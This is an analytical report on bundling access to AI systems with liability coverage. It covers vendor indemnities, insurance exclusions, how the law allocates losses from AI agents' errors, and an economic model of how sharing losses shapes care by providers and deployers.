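# Bundling AI access with liability coverage: effects on control, safety incentives and market power

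## Who pays when AI causes harm, and how coverage is attached to access

Under bundled AI coverage, a business that pays for access to an AI system also gets a promise that someone else will bear part of the losses from using it. The promise can come from the system's developer, an outside insurer, or an insurer that the developer owns. This matters for AI safety because changing who bears a loss also changes who has reason to prevent it. A developer that pays for its customers' accidents may build a safer system. It may also want to monitor what those customers do, and they may find it hard to leave.

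### A retailer's agent and three claims

The provider builds an AI model or agent and sells access to it. The deployer is the business that uses the AI in its own operations or products. An application developer often works between them, adding its own software and instructions to the provider's model and selling the finished tool. The EU AI Act defines these roles a little differently. Under the definitions that *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) uses to classify AI incidents, a provider is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. An application developer that sells an agent under its own brand is therefore also a provider, even though another company supplies the model.

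The remaining parties are the insurer, which pays specified losses in return for a fee (the premium), and the injured third party, who often has no contract with anyone in the chain. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, an analysis of 499 publicly reported incidents, found that the harm extended beyond the systems' users.

Suppose a retailer buys a customer-service agent for its website from an application developer, which runs the agent on a provider's model. In one week, the agent promises a customer a refund the retailer never offered, shows another customer's address and order history to a stranger, and answers a question by reproducing several paragraphs of a copyrighted book.

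The customer with the refund promise would sue the retailer and would probably win. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy in 2022, and a Canadian tribunal made the airline honor it. The retailer would then try to recover its loss from the companies that supplied the AI. Its best hope would be a warranty, a promise that a product will meet a stated standard. But according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from a Washington think tank, AI vendors' contracts typically contain no performance warranties and cap the vendor's liability at twelve months of fees. Such a cap would not matter for a loss as small as Air Canada's, which was 812 Canadian dollars, but it would matter if the mistake were repeated. Suppose the retailer pays $60,000 a year for the agent, which makes the same false promise to 5,000 customers at $100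 each. The retailer would lose $500,000 and, even if it proved a breach of contract, would recover at most $60,000.

For the leaked data, the customer would again sue the retailer, which collected the data, and a privacy regulator might also step in. Fault is harder to establish. The retailer may have given the agent access to customer records without a check on who was asking, the application developer's software may have mixed up two conversations, or the provider may have leaked stored conversations from its own servers. The customer does not have to identify the cause, but the retailer must do so to recover its money. It may lack the evidence, because without proper logs it is often impossible to tell a fault in the model from a mistake in how a vendor's customer set it up (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*). Unless the retailer has negotiated better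 terms, the cap on the vendor's liability applies here too.

The owner of the copyrighted book could sue any of the three companies, since the retailer displayed the text and the provider's model produced it. This is the only claim the retailer has a good chance of passing on. CSIS reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all give business customers an indemnity against intellectual property claims, subject to conditions. An indemnity is a contractual promise to defend another party against specified claims and pay the resulting costs.

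### What the law fixes and what it leaves to contract

Liability is the legal duty to pay for a harm. In the United States, an injured person mostly relies on state law and usually has to prove either negligence (a failure to take reasonable care) or a defect in a product. Many scholars think AI systems are so opaque that injured people ordinarily won't be able to prove either, according to an abstract by the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld reprinted on LexBlog. Mainstream theory therefore favors strict liability, under which commercial suppliers pay without proof of fault. Geistfeld argues that this theory biases the analysis toward strict liability. US courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. Some states are writing their own rules. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that Colorado's 2026 law divides fault between developers and deployers according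 to each one's share, though only in certain discrimination suits.

The EU has had common product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the new version, Directive 2024/2853, into national law. Under the directive, software is a product, even when customers use it over a network, and manufacturers cannot use a contract to limit or exclude their liability to an injured person. The injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but courts may presume some of this where the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

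The directive covers a narrow set of harms. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. The directive also covers damage to private property and the destruction of private data. None of the retailer's three claims qualifies, because the refund is lost money, the leak is an invasion of privacy (for which EU data protection law gives a separate claim), and copyright has its own statutes. The directive would apply if the agent gave a customer wiring instructions that started a house fire. Even then, the ban on contracting out of liability protects the customer, not the retailer, so the companies in the chain can still agree among themselves who pays.

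A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to bring fault-based claims over AI harms, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with a lawmaker who wants new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, that the European Parliament is divided on whether to revive such rules. On both sides of the Atlantic, contracts and insurance therefore mostly determine who pays for the ordinary losses of a business like the retailer.

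### What changes when a loss moves

Every insurance policy has a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay, and exclusions, which are clauses that remove certain losses from coverage. An insurer can afford large claims because it collects premiums from many customers who seldom suffer losses at the same time. Warehouse fires in Ohio and Spain, for example, have separate causes. AI failures may share a cause. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold over 80% of the enterprise market for access to foundation models (the large general-purpose models under most AI products). A defect in one model could therefore cause losses for many customers at once, known as correlated losses.

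Coverage also creates what economists call moral hazard. If somebody else pays for the false refund promises a retailer's agent makes, the retailer has less reason to test the agent before each update. Coverage can affect both the retailer's care level and its activity level. The care level is how carefully it runs each conversation, for instance whether an employee must approve refunds above $50. The activity level is how many conversations it hands to the agent. Even a very careful retailer can cause more harm by handing over ten times as many conversations.

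Leaving the loss where it first falls can also weaken the incentive to be careful, because that company may be judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose the application developer is a start-up with $2 million in assets, and its agent could cause $20 million of damage. The start-up can lose at most $2 million, so the other $18 million gives it no reason to be careful. If the loss moves to a provider with more money, the full cost falls on a company that can pay it and perhaps fix the model. But the retailer then has less reason to be careful, unless it keeps a share of the loss or the provider monitors it.

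### Four forms of bundle

The most common form of coverage is a contractual indemnity, which the provider writes into its terms of service and whose cost it recovers through the price of access. No insurer is involved, so the customer is protected only as far as the provider can pay. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing discloses indemnities with no cap.

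Usage-based coverage charges customers according to how much AI they use. Insurers usually estimate a business's exposure from its size or revenue, but these are crude guides because a large firm may run a single internal chatbot while a small one may use AI agents to serve all its customers. Trout and colleagues propose measuring the volume of requests or text instead, through telemetry, the usage data that a system records automatically. The provider already measures use for billing, so it could add a charge for coverage to the same invoice.

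A vendor can also arrange a policy from an outside insurer. When the retailer buys an AI agent, cover for the agent's mistakes is included or offered as an option at checkout. The insurer pays the claims, and the vendor supplies the insurer with customers and often data. Stand-alone insurance policies for AI already exist, with limits of up to about $50 million.

In the fourth form, the provider backs its promise with money it has set aside (self-insurance) or with a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A pure captive insures only its owner's group. According to EconoFact, AI companies have considered using investors' funds in this way because they cannot buy enough cover. CSIS is skeptical that captives protect anyone else and calls the captive "a balance sheet partition" because it moves money around within the group. The total available to pay claims grows only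 if the captive passes some of the risk on to outside insurers. A mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, would differ because it would pool money from several AI companies.

A provider can combine these forms. For example, it might give an indemnity, fund it through a captive and charge for it by use, and the retailer would see only a clause in its contract. The retailer most needs to know whether any of the money is held outside the provider's group, because a defect serious enough to bring claims from thousands of customers would hit the provider at the same time.

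### Silent coverage and the new exclusions

The retailer could rely on the business insurance it already has, as most companies did until recently, often without thinking about it. Silent coverage is cover for a risk that a policy neither expressly includes nor excludes. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* places most of the AI exposure in four kinds of policy: cyber, directors' and officers' liability, general liability, and technology errors and omissions, which covers mistakes by technology firms.

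Over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents sat in silent coverage as of March 2026, according to Trout and colleagues. The figure must be rough, since they describe this exposure as invisible to insurers. Trout also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents and would gain from a switch to dedicated policies. Their account of the problem is still convincing. An insurer that does not know it is covering AI cannot charge for it or learn from the claims, and the customer finds out whether it is covered only after a loss, perhaps in court.

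Insurers have begun to respond by excluding AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, issued optional exclusions that took effect in January 2026. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Umbrella and excess liability challenges in the era of autonomous tech* (2026), forms CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 let an insurer refuse claims for bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury that result from generative AI. These forms would change little for the retailer's refund, which doesn't fall into any of those categories. They could matter for the leak or the copied text, because "personal and advertising injury" includes some privacy and copyright claims. The insurer W.R. Berkley drafted a far broader clause, which CSIS quotes as barring claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, and which would exclude the refund,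 the leak and the copied text.

It is not entirely clear how widely insurers are applying AI exclusions. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for them in 2026, and The Information, a technology news outlet, found in April that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. But insurers don't have to use the exclusions once they are approved, and AIG, one of the companies that filed, has said it has no current plans to use its own. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by mid-November the exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies, and that most policyholders had not checked their cover.

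Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think the worry is overdone. They argue that policies that don't mention AI already cover AI liability, and that explicit AI insurance will grow as cyber insurance did, from almost nothing to $16.6 billion a year in the United States. They may well be right about the long run, but CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and a retailer renewing its policy next spring needs cover sooner than that.

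There seems to be demand for AI insurance that bundles could meet. The Geneva Association's *Nine in ten businesses show interest in insurance cover for Gen AI* (2025) reports a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers. About 90% were interested in cover for generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. These are stated intentions, and buyers who want cover may not want it from their AI vendor.

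### What the incidents and lawsuits record

In September 2026, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research institute RAND published a study of what insurers would be covering. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) summarizes the main results. Of 249 US lawsuits over generative AI, 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models. Of 713 publicly reported incidents, 599 (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes. The study also found that most insurers still neither cover nor exclude AI explicitly, though RAND says it has no data on how many have adopted the ISO exclusions.

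The lawsuits help explain why providers' indemnities concentrate on intellectual property, since that is where the claims are. They offer little evidence about a business like the retailer. Deployers "barely register" in the data, according to Sellers (2026) in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*. Their losses may be rare, too small to reach a court, or filed by insurers under another name. Allianz, a large insurer, takes the last view. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports that the company regards confirmed losses as a small part of the total. Businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk, yet it is not among the top 20 causes in claims data.

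Court records have the same gap. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared recorded AI incidents with US federal court opinions and found that failures and limitations of AI systems made up 26% of the incidents but had no clear counterpart among the opinions. An agent that invents a refund policy is one such failure. An outside insurer pricing the retailer's risk therefore has very little data, while a provider that runs the same model for thousands of businesses is much better placed to count how often it fails.

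## What providers' indemnities cover and the conditions they set

A provider is well placed to count its model's failures, but its standard contract covers very few of them. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon all promise to defend business customers against claims that AI output infringes someone's intellectual property. Customers bear most other losses, and for some kinds of harm they must indemnify and defend the provider.

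### What the five providers promise

Providers all make much the same basic promise, and it covers more than copyright. Microsoft's (2023) promise, as announced, also covered claims over patents, trade secrets and the right of publicity (a person's control over commercial use of their name or image). It excluded defamation claims, and trademark claims that arise from how a customer uses the output in its business.

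Microsoft's indemnity, called the Customer Copyright Commitment, is in its Product Terms, the standard conditions for its online services. Anthropic's is in the indemnification section of its *Commercial Terms of Service*. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) and Google Cloud's service-specific terms each have a clause on output that extends a more general indemnity in the main contract. Amazon's clause is in the service terms of AWS, its cloud business. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in contracts, quotes part of it in *Generative AI indemnification exclusions*.

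| Provider | Version of the terms | Products | Main limits on the promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | June 2026, with one condition reworded in August | Copilots and eligible Azure OpenAI models | Safety systems disabled, or required safeguards missing |
| OpenAI | November 13, 2026 | API; ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | Safety features ignored; output modified or combined with other products |
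| Anthropic | Undated; in force on November 23, 2026 | Paid use under the commercial terms | Claims arising from modification, combination or the customer's own data |
| Google | July 29, 2026 | Listed paid services | Output modified, filters ignored, or use continued after a complaint |
| Amazon | October 13, 2026 | Listed services, including the Nova models | Infringing inputs, among others |

Payment is usually a condition. Anthropic covers "paid use", Google leaves out free services, and Microsoft excluded free and consumer products from the start. OpenAI excludes anything it offers as a beta.

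The indemnity also depends on whose model produced the output. Google's cloud store offers more than 200 models from Google and its partners, but the list of indemnified models that Google Cloud (2026) published in April includes only Google's own, such as Gemini and the image generator Imagen. Customers keep their cover when they fine-tune a Google model, but any cover for a partner's model depends on that partner's terms.

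Anthropic exempts its indemnity from its usual liability cap of twelve months' fees, and OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 does the same. If a customer that pays $60,000 a year loses a covered copyright suit for $300,000, the provider owes the full $300,000.

### Microsoft's conditions

Microsoft sets few conditions for a customer whose employees use Copilot in Word, where Microsoft sets the safety systems. The customer must leave those systems on, have the rights to its inputs, and avoid using output that it knows or should know is likely to infringe. A business that builds its own agent on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, can change the instructions and filters. It must also meet the engineering requirements in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, most of which took effect in December 2023. Microsoft revised the list in March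 2026, so some settings may have changed since.

The agent must include a metaprompt, an instruction the model receives before any user's message, telling it to avoid copyright infringement. Microsoft supplies sample wording. The instruction takes almost no effort to add, but it gives the provider some influence over how the customer's product behaves in every conversation, including those where a long quotation would be lawful.

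The customer must also test the agent for reproduced content, for example by having people try to make it copy protected text. If the tests find significant and continuing reproduction, the customer must address it. The customer must keep a report of the results and give it to Microsoft when making a claim. This requirement affects how the customer develops the agent, since someone has to design the tests, run them and approve the fixes. If the tests find copied passages and the customer launches the agent anyway, Microsoft would use the report to refuse the claim under the rule about knowledge.

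To be covered, an agent that writes open-ended text must run Microsoft's filter for protected text in blocking mode. For code, the customer may instead choose a mode that lets the code through with a note of its source, but the customer must then comply with the license cited. Both kinds of agent must also block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. This helps protect privacy as well as copyright, because a prompt that can extract a book might also extract another shopper's order history. Customers can get faster replies by choosing an asynchronous filter, which checks text after releasing it, but Microsoft does not cover any passage that the filter later flags as protected.

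Microsoft can change the requirements after the customer has signed. The Product Terms in force when a subscription begins stay fixed until renewal, but they refer to a list of mitigations on a separate page, which Microsoft can update in the meantime. Customers generally get six months to adopt a new requirement for an existing service, but a requirement for a new feature can apply from launch. A business with a three-year subscription may therefore have to rebuild part of its agent in the second year or lose its cover.

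Recent edits show how easily a customer could miss such a change. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by an independent adviser on Microsoft licensing, explains that since August the list has applied to every covered product with configurable safety systems, even if the customer keeps the default settings. In June, SAMexpert noticed that Microsoft had removed the sentence naming Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, as a covered product, without announcing the change. Copilot Studio stayed covered through the separate page. That page also excludes the output of any outside model a customer connects to Copilot Studio, unless the model runs in Azure OpenAI and meets the requirements there.

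Finally, the customer has to prove that it complied. Microsoft asks for proof when a claim arrives, which may be long after the agent produced the disputed text, so the customer needs records of its settings from when the text was produced. Besides losing cover, a customer that missed a condition may have to defend Microsoft against intellectual property claims over the output, because the clause that suspends this duty is the same one that commits Microsoft to defend the customer.

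These conditions let Microsoft shape how its customers build without having to inspect them or threaten to cut them off. This seems a reasonable way to get precautions from the party best placed to take them, but it works only if customers know about the conditions, and many may not. Berry (2025), an analyst at the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, judged that few customers would meet them. Foley (2023), in *Why Microsoft's Copilot Copyright Commitment may not mean much for customers (yet)*, interviewed his colleague Michael Cherry soon after the announcement. Cherry thought one condition might work as a "Get Out of Jail Free" card for Microsoft, because people often don't know whether they have the right to use a piece of content. He also expected customers to assume that they were covered and could use Copilot as much as they liked. Customers who assume this without meeting the conditions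 take no extra care and aren't covered.

### The exclusions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI sets no list of engineering tasks. Instead, it withdraws its output indemnity in six situations:

- the customer or its users knew, or should have known, that the output was infringing or likely to infringe
- they disabled, ignored or did not use relevant citation, filtering or safety features
- someone modified the output, or used it in combination with products or services from outside OpenAI
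- the customer had no right to use the input or the fine-tuning files
- the claim concerns trademarks and the use of output in trade
- the output came from a third party's offering

OpenAI's exclusion for safety features is broader than Microsoft's, because a customer can lose its cover by failing to use a feature it never noticed. Microsoft's list takes more work to follow, but a customer can read it and know what is required. An OpenAI customer has to judge which features were "relevant", and learns whether it was right only when it makes a claim.

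OpenAI's exclusion for modified or combined output could matter even more. Hardly any business shows a model's raw output to the public. A retailer's agent combines the model with a product database, a payment system and a website, mostly from other companies. Read literally, the exclusion would leave nearly every commercial agent without coverage. OpenAI may not intend that reading, and an arbitrator might reject it, but a careful buyer would ask for narrower wording. The exclusion also gives customers a reason to buy from a single supplier.

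Anthropic also excludes modifications and combinations, but only "to the extent" that the claim arises from them. If Claude, Anthropic's model, reproduces a chapter of a novel that was in its training data, the retailer's payment software did not cause the infringement, and the indemnity should still apply. This limit probably makes Anthropic's promise the stronger one for a business that builds agents. Anthropic also has no separate exclusion for unused safety features. It does exclude claims that arise from a breach of the agreement, which incorporates its usage policy. It also excludes claims over patented inventions that appear in an output, so a company that builds a pump Claude designed bears the patent risk itself.

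Google covers only unmodified output, and it does not cover further use of disputed output once the rights holder has complained. A second indemnity covers claims over the data Google used to train its models, and none of the five exclusions in the output clause applies to it. This adds limited protection, since a customer that had no part in the training is unlikely to be sued over it.

A customer that claims under the indemnity also gives up control of its case to OpenAI or Anthropic, which chooses the lawyers and the strategy. An Anthropic customer may reject a settlement that requires it to admit wrongdoing, and OpenAI needs its customer's consent to settle unless the settlement leaves the customer free of liability. If OpenAI thinks a service is likely to attract an infringement claim, it can obtain a license, replace the service or, if neither is practicable, end the contract and refund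 any prepaid fees. If the contract ended, a retailer that had built its customer service agent around the model would lose the use of that agent, even though its legal bill would be paid.

### The retailer's three claims under these terms

A provider's indemnity may not cover the business that displayed the text. In the running example, that business is the retailer, which has no contract with the provider because the provider's customer is the application developer. Anthropic, for instance, promises to defend its customer and that customer's personnel, successors and assigns, but not the customer's own customers. If the owner of the copyrighted book sues only the retailer, the retailer depends on what the developer promised it and on the developer's ability to pay.

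The retailer might instead have built the agent itself, as the provider's direct customer. Anthropic would then probably cover the book claim if the model had reproduced the passage from its training data, but not if an employee had loaded the book into the agent's reference files. Google would probably cover it too, as long as the retailer had left the filters alone and stopped using the passage once the owner complained. OpenAI's coverage would depend on how an arbitrator read the combination exclusion, and Microsoft's on whether the retailer could produce its metaprompt, test report and filter settings.

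None of the five indemnities covers the false refund, because a broken promise about money is not an intellectual property claim. The retailer would have to show that the provider broke the contract, and providers promise little in their contracts. OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation but disclaims any promise that the content will be accurate. Anthropic provides its services "as is" and makes the customer responsible for deciding whether a person should review the output. Its customers must also warn their own users that factual statements in the output may be false.

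The cap on liability covers a much smaller share of losses when one fault affects many of an application developer's customers. Suppose the developer sells the same agent to 50 retailers and pays the provider $1 million a year. After a model update, all 50 agents start promising false refunds, which cost each retailer $500,000, or $25 million in total. Even if the developer could prove a breach, it would recover at most $1 million from the provider, or 4% of the losses, and the retailers would have to divide whatever the developer could pay them.

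A claim over the leaked order history is more likely to succeed, but only if the provider caused the leak. OpenAI's 2025 agreement mostly rules out claims for indirect losses but allows them if OpenAI breaches its own security commitments. Even then, the total cannot exceed twelve months' fees unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted willfully. Anthropic's cap applies even to negligence, and its terms exclude compensation for lost data. According to SAMexpert, Microsoft accepted liability in June 2026 for mishandling the web searches that Copilot Studio agents send to its search engine, up to the same limits as for other customer data. All these terms concern the provider's own systems, so if the agent leaks an address because the retailer gave it access to too many records, the retailer bears the loss.

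The contracts can also make the customer pay for the provider's losses. If the shopper with the refund promise also sued OpenAI, the OpenAI agreement would require the customer to cover OpenAI's costs, because the claim relates to the customer's application. The cap would not limit this payment, since it excludes both parties' indemnities. Microsoft has a similar rule for what it calls high-risk use, meaning any use in which a failure could kill or seriously injure someone or damage property or the environment. The customer must indemnify Microsoft against the resulting claims, without limit, even if Microsoft was negligent in designing the service. An agent that gives shoppers wiring instructions could well fall under this rule. EU law lets the victim of a house fire sue the manufacturer regardless of any contract, but a clause like Microsoft's is meant to make the retailer reimburse the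 manufacturer afterward.

These reverse indemnities weaken the argument that a provider's coverage will give it an incentive to improve safety. Under the standard terms, the provider takes on copyright losses and tries to shift physical losses to its customers. This is nearly the opposite of an allocation that would encourage providers to prevent serious accidents. The contracts add nothing to the incentives providers already have from their reputation and their direct liability to victims.

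### Mistakes by agents

An agent that can spend money or change files can cause losses that a chatbot cannot. OpenAI's terms for Dots, its personal agents, leave those losses with the user. Under the version of November 13, 2026, users are responsible for what a Dot does and shares on their behalf, including its transactions, and for supervising it in a way that fits the task. If a Dot orders twelve printers instead of one, the user is expected to have given suitable instructions, to notice the charge and to raise it promptly with the bank or payment provider. The terms offer no reimbursement, whether the user was careless or the model misread a clear instruction.

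Providers treat business agents similarly. Microsoft makes the customer "solely responsible" for any agent the customer builds with Microsoft's AI services, even one that starts from Microsoft's own template. Hiring Microsoft's consultants changes little, because since August 2026, according to SAMexpert, Microsoft's default terms have offered no warranty on the code, prompts and agents they leave behind, even when the customer paid for them. Google has not added cover for agents, but by October 2026, according to ConductAtlas, it had extended its use restrictions to them, so customers may not use agents for high-risk activities or emergency calls.

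AWS's indemnity extends to some AI agents, but it covers intellectual property claims over what they generate, not losses caused by their actions. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that AWS added three products to its indemnified services on August 20, including DevOps Agent and Security Agent. If Security Agent writes code that copies a competitor's, AWS may have to defend the customer. The indemnity would not cover the customer's own loss if DevOps Agent shut down its live database, because no third party would be making an intellectual property claim.

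Large customers may negotiate better terms in private, but no provider's standard terms appear to cover losses from an agent's actions. One reason may be that such losses have no natural limit, since an agent can make any kind of mistake. A copyright claim, by contrast, requires an owner, a protected work and a copy.

### How the copyright promise spread

The indemnities appeared within a few months of one another. Microsoft announced its commitment in September 2023. In October, Google Cloud introduced two indemnities of its own and revised its generative AI terms twice. Microsoft extended its commitment to Azure OpenAI on November 15. Later that month, at its annual cloud conference, Amazon offered protection against legal damage from AI output. Reuters' *Amazon looks to lure corporate customers with generative AI safety measures* described the offer as a bid for large corporate accounts.

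In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist interpret this as competition on quality. In their view, rivals had to match Microsoft because a promise to pay is a credible sign of a good product and makes the product easier to sell. All three have ties to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit if buyers came to expect such promises. Microsoft's explanation partly supports them. In *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*, Microsoft executives Smith and Nowbar wrote that customers were worried about being sued, and that a company which charges for a product should treat the legal problems the product causes as its own. They also said that requiring customers to use the filters would create an incentive to respect copyright.

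A less flattering explanation is that the promise cost providers little. Microsoft had defended customers against patent claims for about two decades, so it already had the contract language and legal staff. Copyright owners were mostly suing the developers, who had to fight those cases anyway, and the RAND study of lawsuits found few deployers among the defendants. A provider also has its own reasons to want control of a customer's case, because a ruling that the model's output infringes would hurt it in every other lawsuit.

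The wording of the contracts fits this second explanation better. A provider that wanted to advertise its model's general quality would guarantee the accuracy of its answers, which matters to customers every day, and all these providers decline to do so. An indemnity also does little to help buyers choose among the large providers once they all offer the same one. Competition does explain how quickly indemnities spread, since no provider could risk being the only one without an indemnity when a corporate lawyer asked. But competition seems to have made indemnities a standard sales term rather than pushed providers to build safer models.

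These indemnities have been cheap for providers so far, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's have no cap, and a court decision against one widely used model could bring claims from thousands of its customers at once. No payout under any provider's indemnity appears to be public, so it is hard to tell how often customers have made claims. They may rarely do so, or providers may settle quietly.

A provider may withdraw an indemnity that becomes expensive. In February 2026, AWS stopped defending users of six media services against patent claims over video and audio formats after licensing talks with the patent holders failed, according to The Biggish's *AWS drops patent indemnification for media codecs, pushes liability to customers*. Customers of AI providers are not equally protected against a similar withdrawal. OpenAI's 2025 agreement bars it from materially reducing the output indemnity without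 the customer's written consent. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively.

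## How moving the loss changes the care taken by providers and users

A provider could agree to pay for false refunds and leaked order histories as well as copyright claims. The effect on losses would depend on whether the provider's care or the user's matters more, and on whether either could observe how much care the other takes.

Precautions cost money, so the level of care that prevents the most accidents is not always the best. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives the example of an accident that would cause a loss of 100. Its probability is 15% with no care, 10% with moderate care, which costs 3, and 8% with high care, which costs 6. Adding the cost of care to the expected loss (the probability times the loss) gives a total of 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care, so moderate care is best. A party will choose moderate care if it pays for all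 the harm, but will take no care if it pays for none.

### Two parties who can both prevent the loss

In Shavell's example only one party can prevent the accident, but with AI agents usually at least two can. The provider can test each update and fix the faults that customers report. The retailer can give the agent an accurate refund policy, limit the records it can open and have an employee approve large refunds. Neither can easily see how careful the other is being, a problem economists call double moral hazard. Moving the loss from one party to the other gives the first less reason to be careful and the second more.

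In *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, Cooper and Ross (1985) used this problem to explain why warranties usually cover only part of a buyer's loss. A car maker that paid for every breakdown would have good reason to build the car well, but the owner would have little reason to change the oil. In *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*, Cooper and Ross (1988) describe the best warranty as one that balances the seller's incentive to build quality against the buyer's incentive to take care, and examine why coverage tends to fall as a product ages. They find that, under certain conditions, a two-period warranty works as well as if each party could see what the other was doing. Coverage in an AI contract might decline in a similar way. The provider could cover most losses in the month after a model update, when a new fault is probably the provider's, and less once the retailer has had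 time to test the update.

### A worked example

This example is original, and its numbers are only illustrative. Amounts are in thousands of dollars a year. If nobody takes care, a retailer's agent causes expected losses of 100. Let x be the provider's care and y the retailer's, each from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

The provider's care reduces the expected loss by 60x and costs 30x². The retailer's care reduces it by 20y and costs 10y². For each party, every equal step of care prevents the same amount of loss but costs more than the step before, because people take the cheapest precautions first. Full care by the provider prevents 60 of losses at a cost of 30, a gain of 30. Full care by the retailer prevents 20 at a cost of 10, a gain of 10, so together they can gain at most 40.

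Suppose a contract makes the provider bear a share s of every loss and the retailer bear the remaining 1 − s. The provider increases its care, x, until its marginal saving, 60s, equals its marginal cost, 60x. The retailer increases its care, y, until its marginal saving, 20(1 − s), equals its marginal cost, 20y. Each party's care therefore equals its share of the loss, with x = s and y = 1 − s.

With these choices, the gain from the provider's care is 60s − 30s², or 30(2s − s²). The gain from the retailer's care is 20(1 − s) − 10(1 − s)², or 10(1 − s²). The total gain is therefore 30(2s − s²) + 10(1 − s²).

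| Arrangement | Provider's care | Retailer's care | Expected loss | Cost of care | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bundle (s = 0) | 0 | 1 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Even split (s = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Best split (s = 0.75) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| Full cover (s = 1) | 1 | 0 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Full cover, conditions enforced | 1 | 1 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

As s rises, the gain from the provider's care grows at a rate of 60(1 − s) and the gain from the retailer's care falls at a rate of 20s. The best split is where the two rates are equal, at s = 0.75. The provider's care then contributes 28.125 and the retailer's 4.375, for a total of 32.5.

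The provider should bear a share of the loss equal to its potential gain divided by the combined potential gain of provider and retailer, here 30 out of 40. If the retailer's care were worth 30 and the provider's only 10, the provider should bear a quarter of the loss. Full cover would then gain 10, less than the 30 gained with no bundle.

Full cover does better if the provider can make it conditional on the retailer taking full care. Both parties then take full care and gain 40, which is 7.5 more than the best split achieves. Monitoring the retailer is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 7.5. If it costs more, the parties do better to split the loss without monitoring.

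Without monitoring, the expected loss is 40 under full cover and 50 under the best split, so someone who cared mainly about preventing harm would choose full cover. The split ranks higher overall only because it saves 12.5 on precautions.

The example covers one retailer, but a provider's fix can protect thousands of customers at once. *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (Ge and Zhu, 2023) cites figures of 0.744 minutes for an AI to read a scan and 3.623 minutes for a doctor. At those speeds, a faulty system could misdiagnose nearly five times as many patients as a bad doctor in the same time, and 100 copies of it nearly 500 times as many. A hospital's checks protect only its own patients. The wider reach of a provider's fix is a reason to give the provider a larger share of the loss than a single customer's figures would justify.

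### When one party's care affects the other's

So far we have assumed that each party's care works independently. In practice the two may be complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful. For example, a provider's tool that flags suspicious refund promises is useless unless the retailer assigns someone to read the flags, and that person has nothing to read without the tool.

In the extreme case, the loss falls by 80 times the lower of the two parties' levels of care, with the same costs as before. Full care by both still gains 40, but full cover without conditions now gains nothing, because the retailer has no reason to read the flags and the provider therefore has no reason to build the tool. A 75/25 split can achieve the whole 40 without monitoring, because full care is worthwhile for each party if it expects full care from the other.

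The two kinds of care may instead be substitutes, meaning they do the same job. If the provider's software blocks every refund outside the retailer's policy, having an employee approve refunds adds little. In the extreme case, only the larger of the two reductions counts, so full cover gains 30, the most possible. Forcing the retailer to take full care as well would waste 10. A provider should therefore use its conditions to require things it cannot do itself, such as keeping the refund policy up to date.

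One party's precautions can also change the cost of the other party's precautions, a case that Dharmapala and Hoffmann (2002) analyze. Clear logs lower the retailer's cost of checking its agent, while frequent model updates raise it because the retailer has to repeat its tests. A provider that pays for losses but not for its customers' testing may update too often.

### Cover that depends on care

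The worked example assumes that the provider can enforce its conditions. Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* compares insurers that can observe care with insurers that can't. In his example, a $1,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%, which reduces the average loss by $3,000. An insurer that can see the precaution will lower the premium for full cover from $10,000 to $7,000, so the customer takes the precaution despite being fully insured.

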